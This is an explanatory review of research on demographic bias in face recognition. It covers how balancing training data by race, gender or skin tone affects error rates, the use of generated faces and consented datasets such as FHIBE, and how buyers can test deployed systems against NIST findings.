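Gwilliam and colleagues tested whether balancing a training set by race gives balanced results. Their training data came from BUPT-Balancedface, which has 7,000 people in each of four groups labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They trained on one group at a time and tested on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), which has 6,000 pairs of photographs per group. The model has to say whether each pair shows the same person, so guessing scores about 50 percent. These are the accuracies with ArcFace, averaged over five runs:

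| Trained on | African pairs | Asian pairs | Caucasian pairs | Indian pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asian | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Caucasian | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Indian | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

For African and Caucasian faces, training on the same group gave the best results. For Asian and Indian faces, training on either African or Caucasian faces worked better than training on the same group. What a network learns from one group clearly carries over to others, and some groups are much more useful for training than others.

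To compare mixtures fairly, Gwilliam and colleagues built 89 training sets, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. They measured bias as the variance of the four accuracies.

| Training people | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| African only | 78.9% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 8.8 |
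| Caucasian only | 66.5% | 73.1% | 84.2% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 40.9 |
| 75% African, 25% Caucasian | 78.7% | 73.6% | 82.3% | 77.8% | 78.1% | 9.6 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 0.6 |

Training only on African faces gave a higher average accuracy and a lower variance than training on the balanced set. The same happened with a different loss, where the variance fell from 10.9 to 1.6. The mixture of African and Caucasian faces is more attractive still, because every group did better than with balanced training. The last row has the lowest variance of all 89, but it achieves this by lowering accuracy on Caucasian faces by almost nine points, without improving it for any group.

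Small changes near the balanced mixture are harder to interpret. Gwilliam and colleagues highlight a set with 30 percent African faces, which had a variance of 8.2, compared with 12.2 for a set with 28 percent and 9.4 for one with 40 percent. These differences look like chance, so the evidence against equal shares comes from the larger changes.

It is also unclear why African faces were such good training data. Gwilliam and colleagues found that faces filled more of the picture in the Asian and Indian training photographs than in the other training photographs or the test set, so some of the apparent effect of race may come from cropping. The pairs of strangers in the RFW test set are also the most difficult ones within each group, and these may not be equally difficult across all four groups.

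These experiments do not measure skin tone, and a dataset balanced by race can still lack very dark skin. They therefore cannot show how well any of the models recognises people with a rare skin tone. They also do not show that dark skin itself causes the errors. Gwilliam and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Krishnapriya, Albiero and others that looked for evidence that darker skin causes more false matches and found none.

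### Equal numbers of men and women

Gender balance is easier to vary than skin-tone balance because there are many images of both men and women. The review *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes a common expectation that a gender-balanced training set should remove most of the accuracy gap between men and women. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer, 2020) tested this with 42 training runs, covering three loss functions, two datasets and seven mixtures of men and women.

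The most accurate combination was a margin-based loss with MS1MV2, a large cleaned set of celebrity photographs. The table shows how often these models failed to match two photographs of the same person, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The test photographs show African-Americans, and each training set had about 22,500 people.

| Share of women in training | Matches missed, men | Matches missed, women |
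|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.21% | 1.65% |
| 75% | 0.57% | 1.15% |
| 50% | 0.28% | 1.56% |
| 25% | 0.22% | 1.42% |
| 0% | 0.19% | 2.12% |

With equal numbers of men and women in the training data, the model missed matches for women more than five times as often as for men. The gap was smallest with 75 percent women, both on this test set and on the other three. It narrowed partly because the model did worse on men, whose misses rose from 0.28 to 0.57 percent. The paper's abstract says that a mostly male training set minimises the gap, but its tables and conclusion show the opposite.

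Discarding men to balance the data can also reduce accuracy for women. The full MS1MV2 set had 59,563 people labelled as men and 22,499 labelled as women. When Albiero and colleagues removed 37,000 of the men to make the numbers equal, misses among African-American women rose from 0.30 to 0.41 percent, although the set kept all its photographs of women. On a harder test set of web photographs, the model found 22.3 percent of women's matches, down from 25.7 percent. Training on photographs of men evidently helps a network recognise women. With an ordinary classification loss, however, the balanced set gave better results for both sexes, so the effect of undersampling depends on the training method.

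Cherepanova and colleagues got a similar result on CelebA. They trained six combinations of network and loss on 3,967 people, varying the share of women from none to all, and tested them on 406 men and 406 women. For each test photograph, they checked whether the photograph most similar to it in the test set showed the same person. With equal numbers of men and women in training, the error rate for women was still 1.5 to 1.6 times that for men. The gap closed only when the training set was about 90 percent women.

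Part of the gap exists before training. Cherepanova and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights, and even these matched men more accurately than women. Something in the photographs or in the design of the networks must make men easier to match. Possible causes include longer hair that hides part of the face and make-up that changes from picture to picture.

### Imbalance in the gallery

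Accuracy also depends on who is in the gallery being searched. A false match usually involves someone from the same group, so each person added from a group gives its other members another possible lookalike. In Cherepanova and colleagues' tests, a large network trained with ArcFace identified women correctly 95.0 percent of the time when 41 of the 406 people in the gallery were women, and 92.0 percent when all 406 were. Adding more photographs of each person raised accuracy, because each search had more chances of finding the right person.

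In the worked example, someone from the common group who is not in the gallery has a 27 percent chance of at least one false match when the gallery contains 10,000 people from their own group. For someone from the rare group and 10,000 people from theirs, the chance is 90 percent. (Both figures treat the comparisons as independent.)

Developers often split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so a group that is rare in training is also rare in the test gallery. This can make a biased model look much fairer than it is, because having few similar faces in the gallery lowers the group's error rate and partly hides the effect of having too few training examples. Cherepanova and colleagues trained a network on 397 women and 3,570 men. On a gallery with equal numbers of both, its error rate was 18.6 percent for women and 6.9 percent for men, a ratio of 2.7. On a smaller gallery with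 the same 10 percent share of women as the training set, the rates were 9.4 and 6.4 percent, a ratio of 1.5.

For a skin tone with five people in CelebA's test set, the results could be extremely distorted, because each person has only four possible lookalikes from their own group. A model could score well on these five people and then do badly in a country where most people in the gallery have that skin tone.

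### What a "balanced" test set should balance

Comparing two photographs does not involve searching a gallery, so the number of people in the test should not affect the error rate. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, tested this with samples of 200 people with 15 photographs each, 100 with 20, and 50 with 25, drawn from eight groups defined by race and gender. The scores had nearly the same distribution each time. Testing fewer people makes the results less certain, but testing equal numbers from each group does not guarantee a fair comparison.

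Wu and Bowyer argue that a fair test needs similar head angles, brightness and image quality in every group, and accurate identity labels. They selected such photographs from the VGGFace2 collection and compared the result with a random sample of the same size and with BFW, which draws on the same collection but balances the number of people. For each set, they fixed the threshold using white men. The table shows how many times higher the false match rate was in other groups:

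| Group | BFW | Random sample | Similar picture conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 36 | 31 | 30 |
| Black men | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Asian women | 53 | 27 | 16 |
| White women | 8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

BFW has equal numbers of people from each group, but it is not a neutral test, since it shows larger gaps than the random sample for every group here. Selecting similar pictures narrowed the gap considerably for Asian women but hardly at all for Black women. Picture conditions of the kind Wu and Bowyer measured therefore seem to explain little of the thirtyfold difference between Black women and white men. In the worked example, raising the average score between strangers by about 0.09 would be enough to produce a difference that large.

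Wu and Bowyer kept faces whose skin had medium brightness. This removes badly exposed photographs, but it could also remove very dark-skinned people photographed in good light, so the test set might contain hardly any of the people an auditor cares about. The race labels come from a classifier, and the paper doesn't report skin tone.

Hair and face shape also affect the comparison. When Wu and Bowyer kept only pairs of photographs in which the visible face covered nearly the same area, the gap between men's and women's same-person scores shrank by 24 percent on average. But for Indian and white people, the gap in scores for pairs of different people grew, so matching one property can expose or create a difference elsewhere.

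### Networks that differ on the same data

If the mix of people in the training data alone determined the performance gaps, different networks trained on the same photographs should have similar gaps. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) trained 29 network designs on gender-balanced subsets of CelebA and VGGFace2, using several losses and training settings across 355 runs. For each test photograph, they counted how many photographs of other people were more similar to it than the closest one of the same person. They compared the average counts for men and women.

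The gaps varied widely between network designs. Among reasonably accurate models, overall error correlated only weakly with the gap (0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2), so a team can't assume that the most accurate network is fair.

The researchers then ran an automated search for models that were both accurate and fair, varying the loss, optimiser and learning rate across 729 designs. On CelebA, the search found three models with error rates of 3 to 4 percent and a better combination of error and gender gap than the other highly accurate models. One existing model was hard to beat on fairness but had an error rate of 13 percent.

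Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in the networks themselves, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that design and training settings matter. Because they held the gender balance of the data constant, the experiment provides little evidence of how much the data matter in comparison. Some designs gave quite different results when retrained from another random start, so part of the variation between single runs must be chance. The experiment compared men and women, and a design that works well for women may not help people with rare skin tones.

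### Continuous labels

Balancing a dataset by the number of people with each label ignores differences among people who share a label. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) replaced the four race labels in BUPT-Balancedface with scores for how strongly each person belonged to each group. They trained a classifier to predict the labels, used its confidence in each group to score each photograph, and averaged the scores over each person's photographs.

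To test whether the scores mattered, they removed half of the 7,000 people in one group and retrained the model. For the African group, keeping the 3,500 people with the highest scores gave an accuracy of 92.8 percent on African faces, compared with 91.9 percent for a random half and 90.0 percent for the half with the lowest scores. The choice made at most one percentage point of difference in the other groups. So accuracy can depend on which people represent a group as well as how many. But some people with low scores were probably mislabelled, in which case removing them cleans the data more than it balances it.

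Neto and colleagues then balanced the scores. They repeatedly found the group with the lowest average score and removed its lowest-scoring person, even if this left the groups with different numbers of people. The table compares this with removing people at random:

| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28,000 people | 93.4% | 94.2% | 96.7% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
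| 24,500, random removal | 93.2% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| 24,500, balanced scores | 93.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| 14,000, random removal | 90.0% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| 14,000, balanced scores | 91.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% |

For a given number of people, balancing by score gave more equal results than random removal. Compared with using the full dataset, it narrowed the gap mainly by lowering accuracy on Caucasian faces. With 14,000 people, accuracy was almost equal across the four groups, but it had fallen by 2.4 points on African faces.

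The paper labels these columns "skin tone", but they are the four race groups. The score measures how easily a classifier recognises someone as, say, African, which depends on face shape as well as skin colour. A similar method based on measured skin tone would avoid this problem, but removing people from the dataset could not make up for a shortage of people with very dark skin.

### A loss that compares strangers directly

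Linghu and colleagues try to reduce crowding by changing the loss. They keep ArcFace and add a second term, the supervised contrastive loss, which compares photographs with one another instead of with class centres. For each photograph, it rewards similarity to other photographs of the same person and penalises similarity to photographs of different people. The version that improved fairness most reliably penalises similarity only to the ten most similar other people from the same group, who are the most likely false matches.

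On BFW, this lowered the Gini coefficient for false matches from 0.44 to 0.42 with the smaller network and from 0.64 to 0.34 with the larger one. Both networks also recognised a slightly larger share of same-person pairs. The RFW results are much weaker evidence. The coefficients there come in steps of about 0.06, as they would if each system made only about 11 false matches in the whole test. The smaller network's improvement, from 0.64 to 0.58, is one such step, equivalent to a single false match moving from one group to another.

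The method also relies on a form of oversampling, because every training batch includes an equal number of photograph pairs from each group. With four large groups, each person's ten most similar strangers keep changing during training. In a group of 50 people, they would always come from the same 49 people. The loss would push the people in that group further apart, but it could not supply a new face that resembles one of them in a different way.

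### Representation still matters

The mix of people in training still affects accuracy, even though equal counts do not equalise it. In Gwilliam and colleagues' table, a model trained only on Asian faces was right on 58.6 percent of African pairs, not much better than guessing, while one trained on African faces was right on 85.5 percent. Cherepanova and colleagues found that the first few people added from a group help most. A small network misidentified women 11.3 percent of the time when trained on no women, 7.6 percent when trained on 397 and 6.0 percent when trained on 1,984.

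Linghu and colleagues' results give balancing its best support. They trained the same network with ArcFace on BUPT-Balancedface and on BUPT-Globalface, a larger set whose race groups roughly follow the world's population:

| Measure | Balanced, 28,000 people | Unbalanced, 38,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality in false matches, BFW | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Inequality in false matches, RFW | 0.64 | 0.64 |
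| Inequality in false non-matches, BFW | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Inequality in false non-matches, RFW | 0.13 | 0.06 |

On BFW, false matches were far more equal across groups with balanced training. Equality did not change on RFW, but that test contains so few false matches that this is only weak evidence against the BFW result. False non-matches were more equal with the unbalanced set on both tests. The two training sets also differ in size, so neither difference can be attributed to balance alone. Someone concerned mainly about wrongful matches could still reasonably prefer the balanced set.

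Neto and colleagues argue that these datasets were never truly balanced, because equal counts leave differences in image quality, variety and labelling. That is fair, but it changes the claim that balanced data equalises errors. If "balanced" means whatever mixture gives equal errors, the claim is true by definition, and engineers can find the right mixture only by testing. In the experiments on gender, that mixture was 75 percent women with one dataset and about 90 percent with another.

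For a rare skin tone, finding the best mixture can come later. The groups in these experiments had hundreds or thousands of people, and even the 397 women in Cherepanova and colleagues' training set are about eight times as many as the 50 people in the example. With only 50 people, the gain from adding another is likely to be large, which is a reason to collect new identities before adjusting the proportions of the existing ones.

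## Adding new faces, photographed or generated

When copies of 50 people's photographs stop helping, an engineer can take more pictures of the same people, photograph others, or generate faces. More pictures of the same people are usually the easiest to get, and they can add head angles, lighting and glasses missing from the originals. That may well fix a smile classifier that fails in dim light. Such pictures also improved recognition in Gwilliam and colleagues' much larger groups, but more pictures of the same 50 people can't train a passport gate on how a fifty-first person differs from the others.

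### Whose faces to add

In *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023) simulate a company whose audit shows that its recognition system does badly on a group missing from its training data. They train a network on one race group, add people in steps, either from a second group or from the first, and retrain from scratch each time. A run might start with 200 African-American people and add 50 East Asian people at a time. The training set therefore grows with each step, whereas the equal-share experiments kept its size fixed and could only include more of one group by including less of another.

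They repeated this with three network designs (SE-ResNet, CenterLoss and SphereFace) on three datasets, each with four race groups:

| Dataset | Training people per group | Photographs per person | Test people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 180 | 25 | 20 |
| VMER | about 400 | 108 | 24 |
| BUPT-Balancedface, tested on RFW | 5,000 | 18 | 3,000 |

Their measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random pair of photographs of one person gets a higher similarity score than a random pair of photographs of two different people. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1.

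In every combination of dataset and network, adding people from any group raised the AUC of every group, including the group the network had started with. Adding people from the group that did worst at the start helped that group significantly more than adding people from any other group.

Adding faces could still widen the gap between groups. On BUPT-Balancedface, African faces had the lowest AUC at first, and adding African faces narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. Caucasian faces already had the highest AUC, even when the network had trained on none of them, so adding them widened the gap.

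The group with the worst results can therefore differ from the group missing from the data, and only testing can show which is which. Results also differ between datasets on which faces help a missing group most. On VMER, each group's results improved most with faces from that group. On BUPT-Balancedface, African and Caucasian faces improved results on Asian and Indian pairs more than Asian and Indian faces did, as Gwilliam and colleagues had also found. Controlling for how much of the picture each face filled did not remove the pattern, and Hong and colleagues don't know what causes it.

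On VMER and BFW, the advantage of adding a group's own faces over adding other people's shrank as the starting set grew. This is encouraging for a group of 50 people, and it fits Rolf and colleagues' formula, in which the first additions to a group reduce its error most. Adding people from a group also moved the scores for its same-person and different-person pairs further apart, so new faces seem to reduce the crowding of the group's embeddings, which repeated photographs do not.

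AUC can hide large differences in false match rates, though. In the earlier worked example, crowding gave the rare group seven times the false match rate of the common group at a threshold of 0.4, yet their AUCs were 0.99995 and 0.99999. False matches at a passport gate come from the few highest-scoring pairs of strangers, which hardly affect the AUC, so these results don't show that false match rates at a strict threshold became more equal.

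Scale is another limit. Hong and colleagues note that their findings may not carry over to commercial systems such as that of Clearview AI, a face search company that reports having 30 billion images. The test groups are also small, with only 20 people in BFW and 24 in VMER. The experiments start with groups that are absent, which is a simpler case than a group that makes up 0.6 percent of a dataset.

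BUPT-Balancedface, BFW and VMER group faces by race rather than skin tone, and their labels are rough. BUPT-Balancedface's labels come partly from nationality and partly from software, BFW's come from a classifier, and only VMER's come from people who looked at the pictures. None of the datasets has a category for people of mixed race.

### How a generator fills a gap

A generator is a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and the generator trains until its pictures are hard to tell from real ones. A diffusion model, the newer kind, starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture is left.

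Drawing faces at random from such a model does little for a rare group, so the engineer has to steer the generator toward that group. If the group makes up 0.5 percent of the training data and the generator reproduces that proportion, 100,000 new faces will include about 500 from the group, and its share of the enlarged dataset will stay the same.

*Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020) does this by editing generated faces. Suppose that people who wear hats in the training photographs usually wear glasses too. A hat classifier may then rely on glasses as a cue. Breaking the link requires images of people wearing only one of the two. But the generator has learned the same link, so moving its input numbers in the direction that adds glasses tends to add a hat as well.

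The method finds two directions among the input numbers, w_t for the label to predict (hats) and w_g for the feature to separate from it (glasses). Both have length 1, and c is their overlap, w_g·w_t. For a face with input numbers z, the edited face has

z′ = z − 2 × (w_g·z + b_g) / (1 − c²) × (w_g − c × w_t)

where w_g·z + b_g is the glasses score, positive for glasses and negative for none. The last bracket is the glasses direction with its hat part removed. Moving along it leaves the hat score unchanged, and the factor in front makes the move just long enough to reverse the sign of the glasses score. Each random face thus gets a twin with the same hat and the opposite answer on glasses.

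Ramaswamy and colleagues trained attribute classifiers on CelebA's 162,770 training images plus 160,000 such pairs, with gender in place of glasses. For the 14 attributes with the most reliable labels, the gap between men and women in the share of missed positives fell from 16.7 to 13.9 points, and average precision fell from 83.9 to 83.0 percent. The confidence intervals are about five points either way, so the gain is modest.

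Adding only the random generated faces, without their edited twins, left a larger gap than training on the real photographs alone. In a separate comparison, plain reweighting narrowed the gap to 5.7 points, compared with 16.7 for the edited pairs, but average precision was about two points lower and the link between gender and the attributes had reversed. The pairs worked best when the attribute was slightly or moderately more common in one sex. For strongly skewed attributes, they left a gap of 23.9 points, while separate output layers for men and women left 14.9.

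Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, get by without labels for gender:

1. They train a generator on biased photographs, in which most smiling faces belong to women, and find the direction for "smiling" twice with different settings. Both directions also make a face more feminine, but to different degrees.
2. They subtract one direction from the other in the proportion that cancels the smile. The remaining direction changes gender.
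3. They edit every training picture by random amounts both ways along this direction, and train a network to give both versions the same features. A simple classifier then predicts the label from those features.

They used 20,000 CelebA images in which 90 percent fitted the bias. They also tried the method on 10,000 images from UTKFace, another face dataset, with "white or not" as the biased feature. These are the accuracies for the worst group, averaged over five runs:

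| Label to predict | Biased feature | Standard training | With edited faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Male | 70.1% | 81.9% |
| Blond hair | Male | 73.3% | 74.5% |
| Young | Male | 42.0% | 51.3% |
| Gender (UTKFace) | White or not | 83.5% | 89.0% |

Overall accuracy rose slightly in all four cases. But the method only removes a shortcut, so it wouldn't help if the network lacked the features needed for faces with a rare skin tone.

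Both CelebA studies dealt with rare combinations of common attributes, such as smiling men. The generator had thousands of examples of men and of smiles, and only had to combine them. If a skin tone appears in only 0.5 percent of images, the generator has seen few examples of the tone itself. One result from Ramaswamy and colleagues suggests what can happen when examples are scarce. Only 2.3 percent of the training images show someone with a masculine appearance and arched eyebrows. When images were edited to produce that combination, the classifier's eyebrow score shifted by 0.41, although it was meant to stay the same. For a common combination, the shift was 0.09. Either the generator lost the eyebrows or the classifier misread them on a man, and either error would spoil the new training data for the rare faces it was meant to add.

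### Whether generators preserve or amplify the shortage

*Imperfect ImaGANation* (Jain, Olmo and colleagues, 2020) reports that GANs trained on a skewed set of portraits of engineering professors produced minority faces less often than they appeared in the data, and in worse quality. GANs that edit existing pictures lightened the skin of non-white faces. One known cause is mode collapse, which *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) describes as the loss of features present in the training data. A generator can produce only common faces and still get the discriminator to classify them as real, so training does little to improve how it generates rare ones.

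*Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) found that diffusion models also amplified the skew in perceived gender, race and age in their training data, and that GANs stayed closer to the original mix when the training set was large and balanced. *Gaussian Harmony* (2023) trained a diffusion model on the race-balanced FairFace dataset, and the generated faces included a higher share of White faces than the dataset. Balancing the training data further made little difference. Correcting the generator itself brought the output back to the proportions of the training data, so a group that is rare in the training data would still be rare in the output.

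Diffusion models trained on few images are also more likely to reproduce those images, as *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* notes from earlier work. A generator trained on photographs of 40 dark-skinned people may therefore produce the same 40 people with small changes. Adding its images would then amount to oversampling, but it would take more computation, and the number of files would make the group look larger than it is.

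### Synthetic people for training recognition

Face recognition needs more from a generator than attribute classification does, because it requires many different people and several recognisable pictures of each. Based on its benchmark results, *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of synthetic datasets, recommends them for training recognition systems and argues that good design can reduce wrong labels and demographic bias. It describes them as much weaker for testing, so a team that trains on generated people still has to test on real ones.

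*SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the newest collections, with 150,000 images of about 15,000 invented people. A generator produces an embedding for a requested race, age and gender, and other models turn the embedding into a face and place that face in about ten scenes. The collection is far more balanced than ordinary datasets. On a measure that is 0 when all categories are equally common, it scores 0.048, compared with 0.449 for FFHQ, the web collection.

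Although the labels were balanced, some of the generated faces looked too much alike. These mostly had combinations of attributes that were scarce in the generator's own training data, such as rare race or age groups. Karpukhin and colleagues had to discard many of them, which worsened the balance between age groups.

They also used Flux.2, a general image generator, to make 1,000 faces from evenly distributed descriptions. This fixed most of the imbalance in the labels but made the faces more alike than before. The average cosine similarity between a face and its closest match in the set was about 0.8, compared with 0.25 for their own method. At the threshold of 0.4 from the worked example, a recognition system would mistake most of the 1,000 faces for someone else in the set. A network trained on a group of such faces would learn little about telling its members apart, even if the label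 counts showed that the group was well filled.

This approach may not suit very dark skin, for two reasons. The labels cover race, not skin tone. The generator also works with ArcFace embeddings, so if ArcFace places dark-skinned people close together, the generator probably can't produce differences that are missing from the embeddings.

Generated faces still depend on data from real people. The embedding generator was trained on about 50,000 embeddings of faces from three existing datasets. The generated people are on average quite different from their nearest real neighbour (a similarity of about 0.26), but this average doesn't rule out a few close copies.

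### FHIBE, a dataset made with consent

In 2025 Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a dataset of photographs of people who agreed to take part. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from around the world. Companies that Sony hired recruited them online, and the participants sent in ordinary photographs from their own phones or cameras, taken between 2011 and 2024.

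Participants chose from six colour swatches, which Sony matched to the Fitzpatrick types, once for their natural skin tone and once for how their skin looked in the picture. The two answers make it possible to tell dark skin from dim lighting, which no CelebA label allows. Very pale people are the rare group here, with only 5 percent of the labelled images under the lightest swatch and about 29 percent under the darkest.

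Apparent skin tone is hard to check. In the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Sony's paper in *Nature*, experts agreed with the recorded tone only about half the time, less than for any other feature they reviewed. The scale also has only six swatches. The darkest has a lightness (L*) of about 35, and everyone with darker skin than that falls under the same swatch.

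The same supplement compares existing models across the six tones:

| Measure | VI (darkest) | V | IV | III | II | I (lightest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face detection, MTCNN | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Face detection, RetinaFace | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Same-person pairs accepted, FaceNet | 83% | 81% | 82% | 71% | 61% | 60% |
| Same-person pairs accepted, ArcFace | 98% | 97% | 97% | 94% | 92% | 83% |
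| Likeness of a rebuilt face, ReStyle | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The detection scores measure how reliably a detector finds a face and how precisely it draws a box around it. MTCNN, an older detector, did worst on the darkest skin, while RetinaFace did equally well on every tone, so poor detection of dark-skinned faces is a fault of particular detectors.

The recognition results show the opposite pattern, with much better results for the darkest tones, but they are less reassuring than they look. Each group's figure assumes a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and the threshold seems to be set separately for each group, which would hide any difference in false matches at a shared threshold. Each threshold also depends on only about three pairs, because there are 3,000 pairs of different people per group. The lightest group has only 69 people.

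The last row covers ReStyle, a tool that rebuilds a photograph with a GAN trained on FFHQ. Its reconstructions kept less of the person's identity when the skin was dark, as measured with a recognition network. A generator that reproduces dark-skinned people less faithfully from photographs is also a poor source of new dark-skinned faces.

In Springer Nature Communities' *FHIBE*, the project team reports that models tended to do better on younger people and on lighter skin, but results varied by model and task. They varied enough that the general pattern isn't much help to someone choosing a model. The team also found that BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, disproportionately linked people of African ancestry with crime.

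### Consent, cost and the objection to collecting

FHIBE cannot fill a gap in training data because its terms allow only evaluation, apart from work on methods that detect or reduce bias. The terms also forbid using it to test law enforcement tools and certain high-risk tools in areas such as immigration, which may well include passport gates.

Everyone in the pictures signed a consent form that warned of risks such as deepfakes, and received at least their country's minimum wage. They can withdraw at any time. If they do, Sony replaces their pictures and tells every user to delete the old version, but Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that this doesn't affect software others have already built from the data. That matters little for a benchmark but would matter a great deal for a training set, because a model could still be shaped by the pictures of someone who had withdrawn.

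The images cost about $308,500, or roughly $156 per person for five or six pictures each. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform added about $450,000, and neither figure includes the time of the 25 staff. At $156 per person, images of 180 new people, as many as in the smallest groups that Hong and colleagues used, would cost about $28,000. The fixed costs are the main obstacle for a small team. The project took three years, although its leader says in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that the team first thought it "wouldn't be that big of a deal".

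Some people object to such collecting altogether. Hong and colleagues warn that seeking out faces from an under-represented group can violate the group's privacy, and that the improved system may then be used to surveil the group more. They advise developers to assess these harms before collecting anything. Local minimum wages can also be very low, so a company may find it cheapest to photograph the people with the least power to refuse.

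Xiang replies in the same interview that developers who wanted to check their models for bias had to use photographs that others had scraped from the web without permission. FHIBE is meant to show that developers don't have to choose between badly sourced data and no data. Xiang admits that it doesn't yet show how to collect data ethically at the scale companies use for training, and hopes the gap will close as ethical collection gets cheaper and training needs less data.

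Paying volunteers and getting their consent is a good answer to the complaint about how companies get the pictures, but a weaker one to the complaint about surveillance, because it also affects people who never signed a form. Photographs of a thousand volunteers can make a police search more accurate for millions of people with similar skin. Some of them would benefit from fewer wrongful matches, while others would rather the police could not search for their faces at all. FHIBE's ban on testing law-enforcement tools is a response to this concern, but a training set would also need limits on the finished model, which are much harder to enforce once a company has sold it.

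## Checking a face recognition system before and during use

A police force or airport that buys a face recognition system rarely learns whose faces the developer trained it on, but it can still measure the system's errors. It should do so before signing the contract, because the advertised error rate is usually an average over people and photographs unlike those the buyer will use the system on.

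### What to ask for

A buyer or regulator should ask for each group's false match rate and false non-match rate, measured at the threshold and with the cameras the system will actually use. Figures for another threshold are less useful because the gap between groups can widen or shrink as the threshold changes. Developers often recommend a threshold based on their own trials, but NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns that those trials may have involved a different mix of people. NIST advises basing the threshold on the group with the most false positives, which leads to more missed matches in every group.

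If the system searches a gallery, the buyer also needs the false positive rate per search, which is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match. This rate depends on the gallery's size and who is in it, so the test gallery should resemble the real one. The results should include the software version and count photographs the system can't process as misses.

Records of real use reveal only some of the errors. Officers usually discover a false alert when they check it, but a wanted person whom the system misses walks past unnoticed. To measure misses, the operator has to add volunteers' photographs to the gallery and send the volunteers past the cameras, with enough people from each group for a useful confidence interval. NIST also suggests running the installed system offline on a large batch of photographs. The system needs a new test after a camera change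 or software update. Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends that all police forces routinely test for bias, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*.

### The gaps in NIST's tests

A 2019 NIST study found demographic differences in most of the face recognition algorithms it tested. NIST later summarised the gaps with cooperative subjects as small for false non-matches and very large for false matches. False match rates were higher for people from East Asia and Africa, but some Chinese algorithms had higher rates for Europeans, which hints that the faces a developer trains on matter.

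The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, objected that the ratios made small numbers look alarming. False match rates for people from East Africa were up to 100 times the baseline, but outside Somalia nearly all the rates were below 1 percent. The objection is fair for a phone that compares its owner's face with one stored picture, but much weaker for searches, because every person in the gallery adds another chance of a false match.

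NIST's more recent figures, in the explanation it updated in December 2025, still include very large gaps. For example, one algorithm from the company Innovatrics was tested at a threshold meant to produce 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons. Its false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 for pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The photos were good frontal portraits, so bad photography cannot be the main reason for the gaps.

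NIST also searched a gallery of about 350,000 people who had crossed a border. In one example, false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and 19 times as common for West African women. In another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The gallery had about 10,700 West African women and 28,000 Eastern European women, so each West African woman had fewer possible lookalikes. After allowing for this, NIST estimates that false matches per comparison were about 60 times as common for West African women as for Eastern European women in one example, and 4 times as common in another.

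Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, describes the gaps as persistent in the September 2026 results. They differ so much between algorithms that a buyer needs the figures for the specific product.

NIST groups people by region of birth, sex and age and does not measure skin tone, so a buyer concerned about very dark skin has to ask for a skin-tone test separately. NIST's results also don't measure the effect of training on CelebA. Nobody has shown that any of these commercial systems were trained on CelebA, which its owners release only for non-commercial research. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* names under-representation in training data as a possible cause of false positives, but NIST tests finished algorithms and does not vary their training data.

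### What a tenfold gap means in a crowd

Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people who are not on the watchlist. If the system wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, it produces 10 false alerts. If the rate is ten times as high for one group, it produces 100 false alerts for every 100,000 members scanned.

If that group makes up 5 percent of the crowd, its 5,000 members will trigger about 5 false alerts and the other 95,000 people about 9.5. The group then gets about a third of the false alerts, although the average rate has risen only from 1 to about 1.5 in 10,000.

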